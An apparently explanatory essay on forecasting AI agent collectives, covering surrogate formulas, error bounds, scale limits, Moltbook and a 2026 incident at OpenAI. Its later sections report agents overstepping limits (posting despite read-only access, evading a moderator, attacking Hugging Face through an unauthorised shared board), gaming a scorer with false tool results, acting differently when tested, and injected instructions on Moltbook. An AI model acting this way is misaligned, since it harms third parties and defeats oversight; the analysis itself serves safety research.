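Itkin measured individual prediction by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the agent's actual choice. The loss is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.693 for a probability of 0.5. For groups, he ran each surrogate 200 times from every recorded start and compared the group's average opinion, on the scale from −1 to 1, with the recorded average.

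Including the neighbours' opinions improved individual prediction in all 16 combinations of model, type of question and test. On new questions, it also reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion, by 0.032 overall. When the network was new as well, the reduction was 0.024, but the 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.056, so there may have been no real improvement. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved individual prediction in 15 of the 16 combinations but left the group forecasts on new questions practically unchanged.

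In one combination, political statements discussed by Llama agents on new networks, the two measures ranked the formulas in opposite orders:

| Inputs to the formula | Log loss per decision | Error in the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions and the round number | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The same, and the group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The same, and the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

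Itkin picked this case for its clear reversal, so it is not typical of the 16. One possible explanation is that errors can spread between agents when the formula takes account of other agents. If it wrongly switches a few agents to yes, their neighbours become more likely to say yes in the next round. This can't happen with a formula that ignores the other agents.

These formulas left out the personas and the content of the questions, so their errors don't measure the accuracy of the original surrogate. But when Itkin added that information, opinions from earlier rounds still improved predictions of individuals without clearly improving forecasts of groups.

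Itkin then generated new discussions on 20 statements. Adding two earlier rounds made forecasts worse for groups of Gemma agents and better for groups of Qwen agents. To check this, he fixed the formulas and the scoring in advance and recorded 192 more runs on 24 further statements. Neither effect clearly reappeared. The difference between the models may have been peculiar to the first 20 statements, and a forecaster who had used that set to choose a surrogate for each model would have relied on it.

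The 192 runs also included forecasts in which the surrogate was given the first three rounds and predicted the next three. A very simple method did well. It estimates only two probabilities from the observed rounds: that an agent says yes after saying yes, and that it says yes after saying no. If these are 0.95 and 0.30, the share x of agents saying yes becomes x′ = 0.95x + 0.30(1 − x) in the next round, and eventually settles at about 86%.

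For Qwen agents, this method had a mean squared error of 0.0135. A formula that used the neighbours' opinions, which Itkin had fitted to the same three rounds, had an error of 0.144, more than ten times as large. For Gemma agents, the two methods had similar errors. Itkin points out that the comparison covers only one formula with network information, and other such formulas might do better. Still, the result suggests that anyone who proposes an elaborate surrogate should first show that it predicts better than a simple method based on two numbers and a short period of observation.

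### How small errors add up

There is a mathematical limit to how far a group forecast can go wrong when individual predictions are nearly right. Itkin derives it from standard results in information theory. The derivation begins with the error in a single decision. If an agent really says yes with probability p and the surrogate gives probability q, the error is:

d = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

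This is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the true probabilities and the surrogate's. It is 0 if q equals p and positive otherwise. It is the part of the log loss that a perfect surrogate would avoid, since the rest comes from the agent's randomness.

If the 32 agents' choices in a round are independent given what has happened so far, the probability of all the choices together is the product of their separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the agents' errors add up. If the choices are not independent, the total error includes a further term, called the total correlation. Choices can be dependent even when agents decide at the same moment, because two agents may have read the same unusually persuasive message, which the surrogate doesn't account for.

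The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its rounds, so errors also add up across rounds. The total error D is the sum of d over all agents and rounds, averaged over the situations that arise in real runs, plus the correlation terms.

Finally, a theorem called Pinsker's inequality turns D into a limit on the forecast. For any group outcome measured by a number that can vary over a range R:

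|true average − surrogate's average| ≤ R · √(D/2)

For the probability of an event, such as the group ending with a majority for yes, R is 1. Suppose a surrogate has an error of 0.001 per decision and the correlation terms are zero. This error is small, equivalent to predicting 52.2% when the truth is 50%. But 32 agents make 256 decisions over eight rounds, so D is 0.256 and the limit is √0.128, or about 0.36. If the surrogate forecasts a 50% chance of a yes majority, the calculation guarantees only that the true chance is between 14% and 86%.

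The actual error may be much smaller, because mistakes can cancel or have no effect on the outcome. If the agents ignored one another, a surrogate that overstated the probability of yes by 2.2 percentage points in every decision would overstate the expected share of yes answers by only 2.2 points. But suppose 32 agents start evenly divided and follow the majority, so that when a share x says yes, each says yes in the next round with probability 0.5 + 1.5(x − 0.5). The real group is equally likely to end with a yes or a no majority. A surrogate with the same 2.2-point bias would forecast a yes majority about 70% of the time, an error of 20 points.

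To guarantee a forecast within 3 points for the 256 decisions, the error per decision would have to be below 0.000007, which is equivalent to predicting 50.2% when the true probability is 50%. More decisions would require an even smaller error. At an error of 0.001 per decision, the limit reaches 1 after 2,000 decisions and no longer rules anything out.

The surrogates that Itkin fitted to the recorded runs were well beyond this point. Adding earlier rounds reduced the log loss by 0.0116 per decision on new questions, so the surrogates without those rounds must have had an average error at least that large. Over 256 decisions this comes to about 3, which gives a limit above 1. The inequality therefore guarantees nothing about these surrogates' group forecasts, and the only way to test the forecasts is to compare them with real runs.

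### Predicting the size at which a mechanism fails

A surrogate fitted to groups of 32 may also be wrong about groups of 3,000. In Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, the aim is to predict from small tests whether a social mechanism, such as gossip or punishment, will still work in a large population. They split the effect of a mechanism in a population of N agents into the routes by which it reaches an agent's decisions:

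E(N) = Σ q(N) · Δ(N) + interactions

For each route, q is the share of decisions it reaches, and Δ is how much it changes a decision it reaches. A forecaster can often calculate q from the program that connects the agents, but has to measure Δ by presenting single decisions to the language model. If a route is unknown, or the routes interact in an unknown way, Wu and Xiao do not predict the total.

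They first tested this on simple programmed agents. In one simulation, an agent cheated by its partner told four others chosen at random. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which the deciding agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and the effect of gossip nearly vanished. In a second version, with a public record that every agent could read, the share stayed near 93% and the effect remained. The agents reacted to gossip in the same way in both versions.

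Wu and Xiao predicted that the population size at which gossip fails would be proportional to f·τ, where f is the number of agents each report reaches and τ is the number of rounds each agent remembers it. They expected this because at most about f·τ agents know of a partner's recent misconduct at any time. With four listeners and ten rounds, that is up to 40 agents, which would be everyone in a population of 40 but only 1% of a population of 4,000.

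Their predictions had mixed success:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The failure size is proportional to f·τ, when agents can remember at most 20 reports | Failed: doubling f·τ raised the failure size by about 19% |
| The same, with unlimited memory and a different definition of failure | Succeeded: doubling f·τ doubled the failure size |
| 20 values produced by another group's cooperation program | All 20 correct |
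| In a repeat test, a language model's usual rate of giving meets a threshold set in advance | Failed |

The first failure probably occurred because new reports pushed old ones out of memory before τ rounds had passed. But Wu and Xiao changed both the memory and the definition of failure in the second test, so they can't be sure which change made the difference. The outside program involved no chance, so the 20 correct values show only that Wu and Xiao had worked out its consequences correctly, as they say themselves.

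The wording of a report strongly affected how language models responded. The agents played a game in which each could give part of its money to a partner. When a prompt stated how many participants had reported the partner, responses depended on that number, and population size had no detectable effect. When the prompt also gave the number as a percentage, population size did affect responses. A mechanism could therefore seem to keep working or to fail as the population grew, depending on whether the developer included the percentage.

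A surrogate's formula can likewise use either the sum or the average of the neighbours' opinions. Itkin found that using averages instead of sums slightly improved predictions of individual agents on new questions, but worsened group forecasts on new networks, where agents had different numbers of neighbours.

In a full test, Wu and Xiao let language models make the decisions, while an ordinary program passed on the gossip and one scripted agent behaved badly. In a population of eight, the gossip led to ten punishments, some of which set off further ones. In a population of 64, it reached none of the 945 decisions. Excluding the known final round, the sum of the routes matched the total effect exactly at both sizes. The match at 64 was guaranteed, because gossip that reaches no decision has no effect, so only the population of eight tests the sum.

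The failed prediction about the rate of giving shows a risk in every method that relies on past measurements. When the language model had no information about its partner, its rate of giving rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the provider had not changed the model's name. The direction of the main effects was more stable, and a report about the current partner still reduced giving. A surrogate fitted to a commercial model may therefore go out of date without warning, and the levels it predicts are likely to become inaccurate before the directions do.

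### Information that only the group carries

A surrogate that predicts agents one at a time may miss information that is visible only in several agents together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, ICLR 2026) proposes a test for such information. The test checks whether the group's present state predicts the group's future better than the present states of its members do individually.

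The test uses mutual information, written I and measured in bits. If V(t) is some feature of the whole group at time t, and x(t) is the state of one member, the main quantity is:

Ψ = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − Σ I(x(t); V(t+1))

The sum runs over all members. A positive Ψ means the group feature contains information about its own future that no single member contains.

Suppose agents A and B each choose between Tuesday and Thursday in every round, and A always chooses by tossing a coin. In the first round, they agree or disagree by chance. After that, B chooses the same day as A if they agreed in the previous round, and the other day if they did not. An observer who sees both choices in one round can tell whether the agents will agree in the next, but seeing only one agent's choice gives no information about this. Whether they agree therefore gives one bit about future agreement, each agent's choice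 alone gives zero, and Ψ is 1.

Ψ can be negative even when such information exists. If three agents keep repeating the same word, any one of them is enough to predict the group's whole future, and the formula subtracts the same bit three times. Riedl therefore adds a second test, which takes agents in pairs and separates the information available from either agent alone, from only one of them, and only from the two together. Chance patterns in short recordings can make mutual information look larger than it is, so the results of both tests need to be compared with data in which any real connection has been broken.

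Riedl applied the tests to groups of agents whose guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not send each other messages and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Groups with plain instructions showed information of this kind over time, but little coordination between members. Agents given personas took on stable, distinct roles. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement one another.

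Emergence in this statistical sense differs from Bedau's weak emergence, and either can occur without the other. In the example with A and B, Ψ is positive, but predicting the group does not require simulation, because if the two agree in the first round, they will agree in the millionth. Suppose instead that one agent runs Rule 30 from a random starting row while the others do nothing, and the group's decision depends on the middle cell. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find a decision many rounds ahead is to simulate the rounds before it. But that one agent's row already contains all the information about the group's future, so Ψ cannot be positive.

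A positive result can still help someone building a surrogate by revealing a missing input. The formula in *Physics of Agents* adds up the opinions of an agent's friendly neighbours. If an agent has two of them, the sum is 2 when both say yes, −2 when both say no, and 0 when they disagree. The predicted probability of a yes can only rise or only fall as the sum increases, so the formula can't describe an agent that says yes when its neighbours agree with each other and no when they disagree. Adding an input for whether the neighbours agree would fix this, but recording more data would not.

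## What a simulation of the known components leaves out

If the builder of a surrogate leaves out an input, more data will not supply it, and a full simulation has the same weakness. The argument from access assumes that the forecaster knows every interaction rule and every outside input. This is hard to check because a list of components doesn't show what is missing.

The assumption is most plausible for a closed collective, which receives nothing from outside after it starts. An example is five agents debating a question on one computer without a network connection. An open collective keeps receiving material from people, websites or programs that the forecaster doesn't control, and agents may join or leave it. Whether a collective is closed depends on what its agents can reach, which may be more than its designers intended.

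### Five kinds of outside input

A simulation can replay past behavior from a record of the inputs, but to forecast behavior it needs the probability of each possible input. Past records can be used to estimate this only for inputs that resemble earlier ones.

| Outside input | What an operator can record | What old records give as a distribution | What a forecaster can only guess |
|---|---|---|---|
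| People | Messages sent through the operator's own software | Topics, wording and timing of common requests | The message of someone looking for a weakness |
| Web pages | A copy of each page an agent reads | How often pages change or fail to load | Pages that nobody has written yet |
| Tools run by others | Each request and its answer | Delays, errors, answers to common requests | Answers to new kinds of request, undocumented features |
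| Models whose weights others hold | The text they send | Their responses to prompts the forecaster can send them | Their private instructions, the provider's next update |
| Later changes to memory or weights | Each saved version | How often owners make changes | What the next change will contain |

People are hard to replay from a record because they react to what the agents do. The Nightingale Collective's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes agents that left about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki, though they were only supposed to read the web. According to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026), a human moderator deleted thousands of these posts by hand in June. The agents noticed that the deletions went in alphabetical order and began creating backup pages whose names started with "ZZZ". The moderator deleted about 100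 pages a day, while the agents created about 400.

If a forecaster had copied those deletions into a new run, the simulated moderator would have tried to delete pages that did not exist. The simulation would need a rule for how the moderator responds to whatever the agents write. In the notation of the update rule, a person produces e(t), which depends on s(t).

Tools are easier to simulate if the forecaster has their code and data. The calendar in the earlier example could then become part of the update rule. But if another company runs the calendar, the forecaster has only a log of past answers. If that log covers only Tuesday, the forecaster can't use it to answer a simulated agent's query about Wednesday.

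A forecaster can sometimes measure the response function of another company's model without its weights, as Flint and colleagues did, but the measurement may go out of date without notice. An opponent's agent in a negotiation is harder to measure because it has private instructions and the forecaster can't send it test prompts. The forecaster can only assign probabilities to its possible instructions, and a small difference in their wording may change the result.

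Notes that agents write for themselves, including changes to their own instructions, are part of the micro-state, so a full simulation produces them as it runs. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that can rewrite the file defining their personality if their owners permit it, which sometimes causes the personality to drift. Edits by owners and retraining by developers come from outside the simulated system. Retraining can also create a slow feedback loop, because developers may train later models on what the agents wrote. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) studied the effects of training on posts from a social network for AI agents.

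### Moltbook, an open population

That network, Moltbook, opened on 28 January 2026. People set up the agents, which then post and comment. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write text files defining an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners leave the agent more freedom than others do.

Early posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity became famous as examples of emergence. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how many agents were acting without human prompting. The usual software wakes an agent at regular intervals of four hours or more, and an owner who tells the agent to post immediately makes the timing irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of the times between an agent's posts by their mean, and takes a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a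 sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. None of six viral phenomena started with a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is only indirect evidence. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours during the two weeks of the study. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the rest of that time would score slightly above 1 if the shutdown counted as one of its intervals, so the method works only if it excludes the shutdown. Other evidence also points to people. *The Moltbook Files* cites a finding that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, although agents running on laptops would also stop when their owners closed the laptops. Journalists found that an unsecured database let anyone post as any agent. Knowing the models' weights would not help predict posts that a person typed.

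The platform's operator also changed the group's behaviour. Four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments until the platform intervened, after which their share fell to 0.5%. A forecast based on the first days would have been badly wrong about who was commenting. The list of agents also changed quickly. More than 150,000 registered within three days, and three quarters of the agents that Li first classed as autonomous later disappeared from the data.

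Some posts on Moltbook also contain hidden or disguised instructions meant to take control of the agents that read them. Li cites a count in which 2.6% of the content contained such instructions. If an agent reads 100 posts chosen at random, the probability that it meets at least one is 1 − 0.974^100, or about 93%. A forecaster can therefore estimate how often an agent will meet an attack, but can't predict what the next attacker will write.

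Researchers disagree about how much the agents influence one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds that they largely ignore feedback and do not adapt to the agents they talk to. *MoltNet* (2026) finds that they post more after receiving many upvotes and then drift away from their stated personas. If the first paper is right, a forecaster could treat most agents separately, and Moltbook would hardly be a collective. *MoltNet*'s finding may not show influence between agents, because an owner who sees a popular post might tell the agent to write more.

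The longest study so far suggests that people affect the direction of the network as well as individual posts. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments written over nearly five months. The output of the 30,076 regularly active agents they followed became less varied over the weeks and slightly more similar to that of other agents. A minority kept producing varied and distinctive posts. In interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53, the owners of these agents said they supplied broad or unusual material and replaced it when the posts became repetitive.

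The researchers chose agents for their novelty and did not assign owners to different practices, so the study can't establish that the owners' efforts caused the variety. If those efforts did cause it, a simulation that ran every agent with its original files would predict too much repetition. A forecaster could use a survey to estimate how often owners step in and include this as a random input, but the new material comes from the owners' interests and experiences.

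### The agents that were supposed to be isolated

A forecaster studying Moltbook at least knows that the agents can read each other's messages. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI communicated with each other even though their developers believed each was working alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for the AI evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

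OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each had its own task and its own isolated computer, but they all got software from one shared service. Agents discovered they could use this service to leave messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

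Under the intended rules, no agent's output could enter another's context, so the agents would not have formed a collective. A forecaster who trusted the rules would have treated them as independent. If one agent in 1,000 would attack an outside company on its own initiative, the forecaster would expect about one attacker among 1,200 agents, and 700 would be practically impossible. But the agents were not independent. Wijk and colleagues report that, of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack grew, over 90% joined the attack.

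OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example of how one agent could influence another. An agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted an approval and a deadline on a shared board. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. Tests of single agents could have revealed either reaction, but only if the tester had thought to show the agent messages from its peers.

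Wijk and colleagues warn that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and that the agents may have exaggerated how well the group was coordinated. Any such exaggeration matters little to whether the intended rules were the actual ones. The update rule includes whatever the software permits, even if the instructions forbid it.

### Whether a faithful simulation would have included the channel

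Whether a simulation would have included the channel depends on what the forecaster copied. A simulation written from the design documents would have lacked it. A simulation that ran the real models, with every weight correct, would also have lacked the channel and given the wrong answer if it replaced the shared service with a simple program that only delivered software.

A copy of the actual service would probably have revealed the channel, because agents found it more than once. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs had been leaving messages in the service since May. The company rebuilt the service in early July for security reasons, which wiped the board, and agents soon set up a new one. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the agents to people in disasters, who turn to whatever means of communication still works. He adds that the agents' similar training, similar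 instructions and access to the same service could also explain why several had the same idea. A forecaster running a full copy would not need to choose between these explanations, because the copy would include all the causes.

However, the copy would have to be large. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, about 6% of them used the board. A random group of ten would include fewer than two such agents about 88% of the time, and a single one would have no other agent to talk to. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with very large reasoning budgets also did the most to drive the incident. A rehearsal with a few agents, easy tasks and small reasoning budgets could therefore have ended without any messages.

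Even a large copy of OpenAI's own system would not have been enough to predict the attack, because the agents used previously unknown flaws and reached other companies' systems. To simulate that, the forecaster would have needed accurate copies of those systems, including the flaws their owners did not know about.

Observing the agents would have taken less work than simulating them. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with the security problem in early July did not know how significant these observations were. Anyone who had added them to the list of interaction rules would have stopped treating the agents as independent.

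Nobody outside the company could repeat the run to test such explanations. Wijk and colleagues had records of just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and most transcripts had small gaps. About 7% of the transcripts contained false tool results, which agents had inserted while testing ways to mislead the automated scorer. The investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such cases.

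The list of channels kept growing. The posts on the German-language wiki came to light in September, and the researchers who found them consider them separate from the July attack. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had also taken unauthorised actions on other websites. The researchers believe these agents were also OpenAI's. One person told Reuters that "we have no idea how much is out there."

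### Agents that recognise a test

A forecaster who rehearses a collective assumes that the agents will behave the same way in the real run. They might not if something in their contexts lets them tell the two apart. An exact copy of a closed collective doesn't have this problem, because the agents' contexts are the same in both. To rehearse an open collective, the forecaster has to invent users, files and web pages, and any of these could look artificial.

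The July incident shows that agents' beliefs about a test can change what a whole group does. The agents knew an automatic scorer would judge them. Most had already found the correct answer to their task by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI says this belief led many agents to keep attacking Hugging Face for days. The belief was false, since OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, and the extra work did not improve their scores.

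So recognising a test does not always make agents behave better. To predict this group, a forecaster would have needed to know what the agents would come to believe about the scorer. The agents got that belief from a research paper and public code that some of them found online, so it was another outside input.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during the same kind of test. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT service. A rate measured in one setting can therefore be a very poor forecast for another, even if the weights are identical. The comparison does not isolate the effect of recognising a test, because the public service's instructions could restrain the model in other ways.

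The opposite error would be more dangerous. Agents might behave well in rehearsals because they recognise them as rehearsals, then behave badly after release, and the comparison does not measure how often this happens. More runs would not solve the problem. If 30,000 runs pass without a harmful event, the forecaster can normally conclude that its probability is below one in 10,000. But if the agents recognise 90% of the rehearsals and always behave well in those, only 3,000 runs are informative and the limit rises to one in 1,000, and if they recognise all of them, the runs set no limit.

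Testers can make test runs more realistic by using real users' messages from recorded conversations instead of invented ones. This works for the first message. But once an agent's answer differs from the recorded one, the user's next message may no longer make sense, which gives the agent another reason to suspect a test.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can become an input to the system it describes. Suppose a forecaster announces the day a group will meet, and the agent that chooses the day has instructions to avoid the announced one. Every announcement will then be wrong. Philosophers have used examples like this to argue that even a fully determined system can be impossible to predict for anyone who has to tell it the prediction.

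The example does not refute the argument from access. The forecaster can work out what the agent will do after each possible announcement, and could write down the correct day and keep it secret. But the forecaster cannot find an announcement that remains true once the agent has read it.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave a partial reply in 1954. They showed that people's reactions do not always make a public forecast wrong, because the forecaster can take the reactions into account. Let f be the share of agents that the forecast says will do something, and g(f) the share that will do it after reading the forecast. The forecast comes true if:

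g(f) = f

Such a value of f is called a fixed point. If g has no jumps, there must be at least one. At f = 0, g(f) can't be below f, and at f = 1 it can't be above f, so the two must be equal at some value of f from 0 to 1.

Suppose many agents share a server and prefer to avoid it when it is busy. If they read a forecast that a share f of them will use it at noon, a share g(f) = 0.9 − 0.6f will use it. If the forecast is 60%, 54% use the server. If the forecaster then changes the forecast to 54%, the share rises to 57.6%. But a forecast of 56.25% is exactly right.

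The reply does not cover the agent that avoids the announced day, because a small change in the forecast can switch that agent's choice. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability f of Thursday, and the agent chooses Thursday if f is below 50% and Tuesday otherwise. No announced probability is then correct. If the agent instead chooses Thursday with probability 1 − f, a forecast of 50% is correct but no more useful than a coin toss.

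Language models do not meet the condition exactly, because they read a forecast as text. The words "49%" and "50%" might produce quite different responses, with nothing in between. But a forecaster who announces whole percentages has only 101 options and can simulate the group's response to each. At 900 runs per option, this takes about 91,000 runs. If the share falls steadily as the announced number rises, the forecaster can halve the range each time and test only about seven options, which takes about 6,300 runs. The best option may still miss by several points.

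There can also be more than one fixed point. In a group that follows the majority, if the published forecast is that a share f will choose option A, the share that does so might be g(f) = 3f² − 2f³. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would then all come true, so a forecaster who publishes one of them is choosing the outcome as well as predicting it.

Operators can avoid this by keeping forecasts out of the agents' contexts, which is easier than keeping election polls from voters. But an agent with web access might find a published forecast, just as agents in the July incident found a paper about their own test. People can also react to a forecast. If a developer reads that a collective will probably attack another company and switches the collective off, the attack never happens. The forecast should therefore state a condition, such as "if nobody changes the safeguards", so that the developer's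 response does not make it wrong.

### Why simulating AI agents means running them

In a 1980 argument about whether computers can think, the philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm does not make anything wet. The program calculates numbers that represent wind and water, and these can be accurate without having any of the storm's effects.

Full simulation of an AI collective is different because the original agents are already programs, and the forecaster runs the same ones. A simulated agent can write a real, working computer program, and its request to delete a database will delete real data if it reaches a real database. The simulation differs from the original only in what its outputs are connected to.

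This makes it risky to forecast rare harms by running the agents. Suppose a harmful event has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each run, and a forecaster does 30,000 runs. If the simulated agents have live tools, these runs will cause about three real accidents on average, just to estimate the risk of a single deployed run.

The July attack happened during a measurement of this kind. OpenAI was testing what its models could do and which safeguards they would need after release, and it had reduced the safeguards for the test. The test harmed Hugging Face even though no customer had used the model.

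Replacing live tools with stand-ins removes much of the danger, but a stand-in may lack the feature the agents would have misused, or may look artificial enough for them to realize they are being tested. A better compromise is to copy the real tools onto isolated machines and watch the agents closely. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running in July. If the forecaster stops a run after such an alert, they can't learn how it would have ended. Counting every stopped run as harmful gives a cautious estimate, provided the monitor misses no harmful runs.

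Response tables and fitted formulas are more like the simulated storm, since a table of probabilities can't break into a computer. But they also omit any channel that their builders did not list. A table for the July agents, built from the intended rules, would have had no row for a message from another agent. Discovering such a channel by simulation requires running real agents in a place where the channel exists. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.
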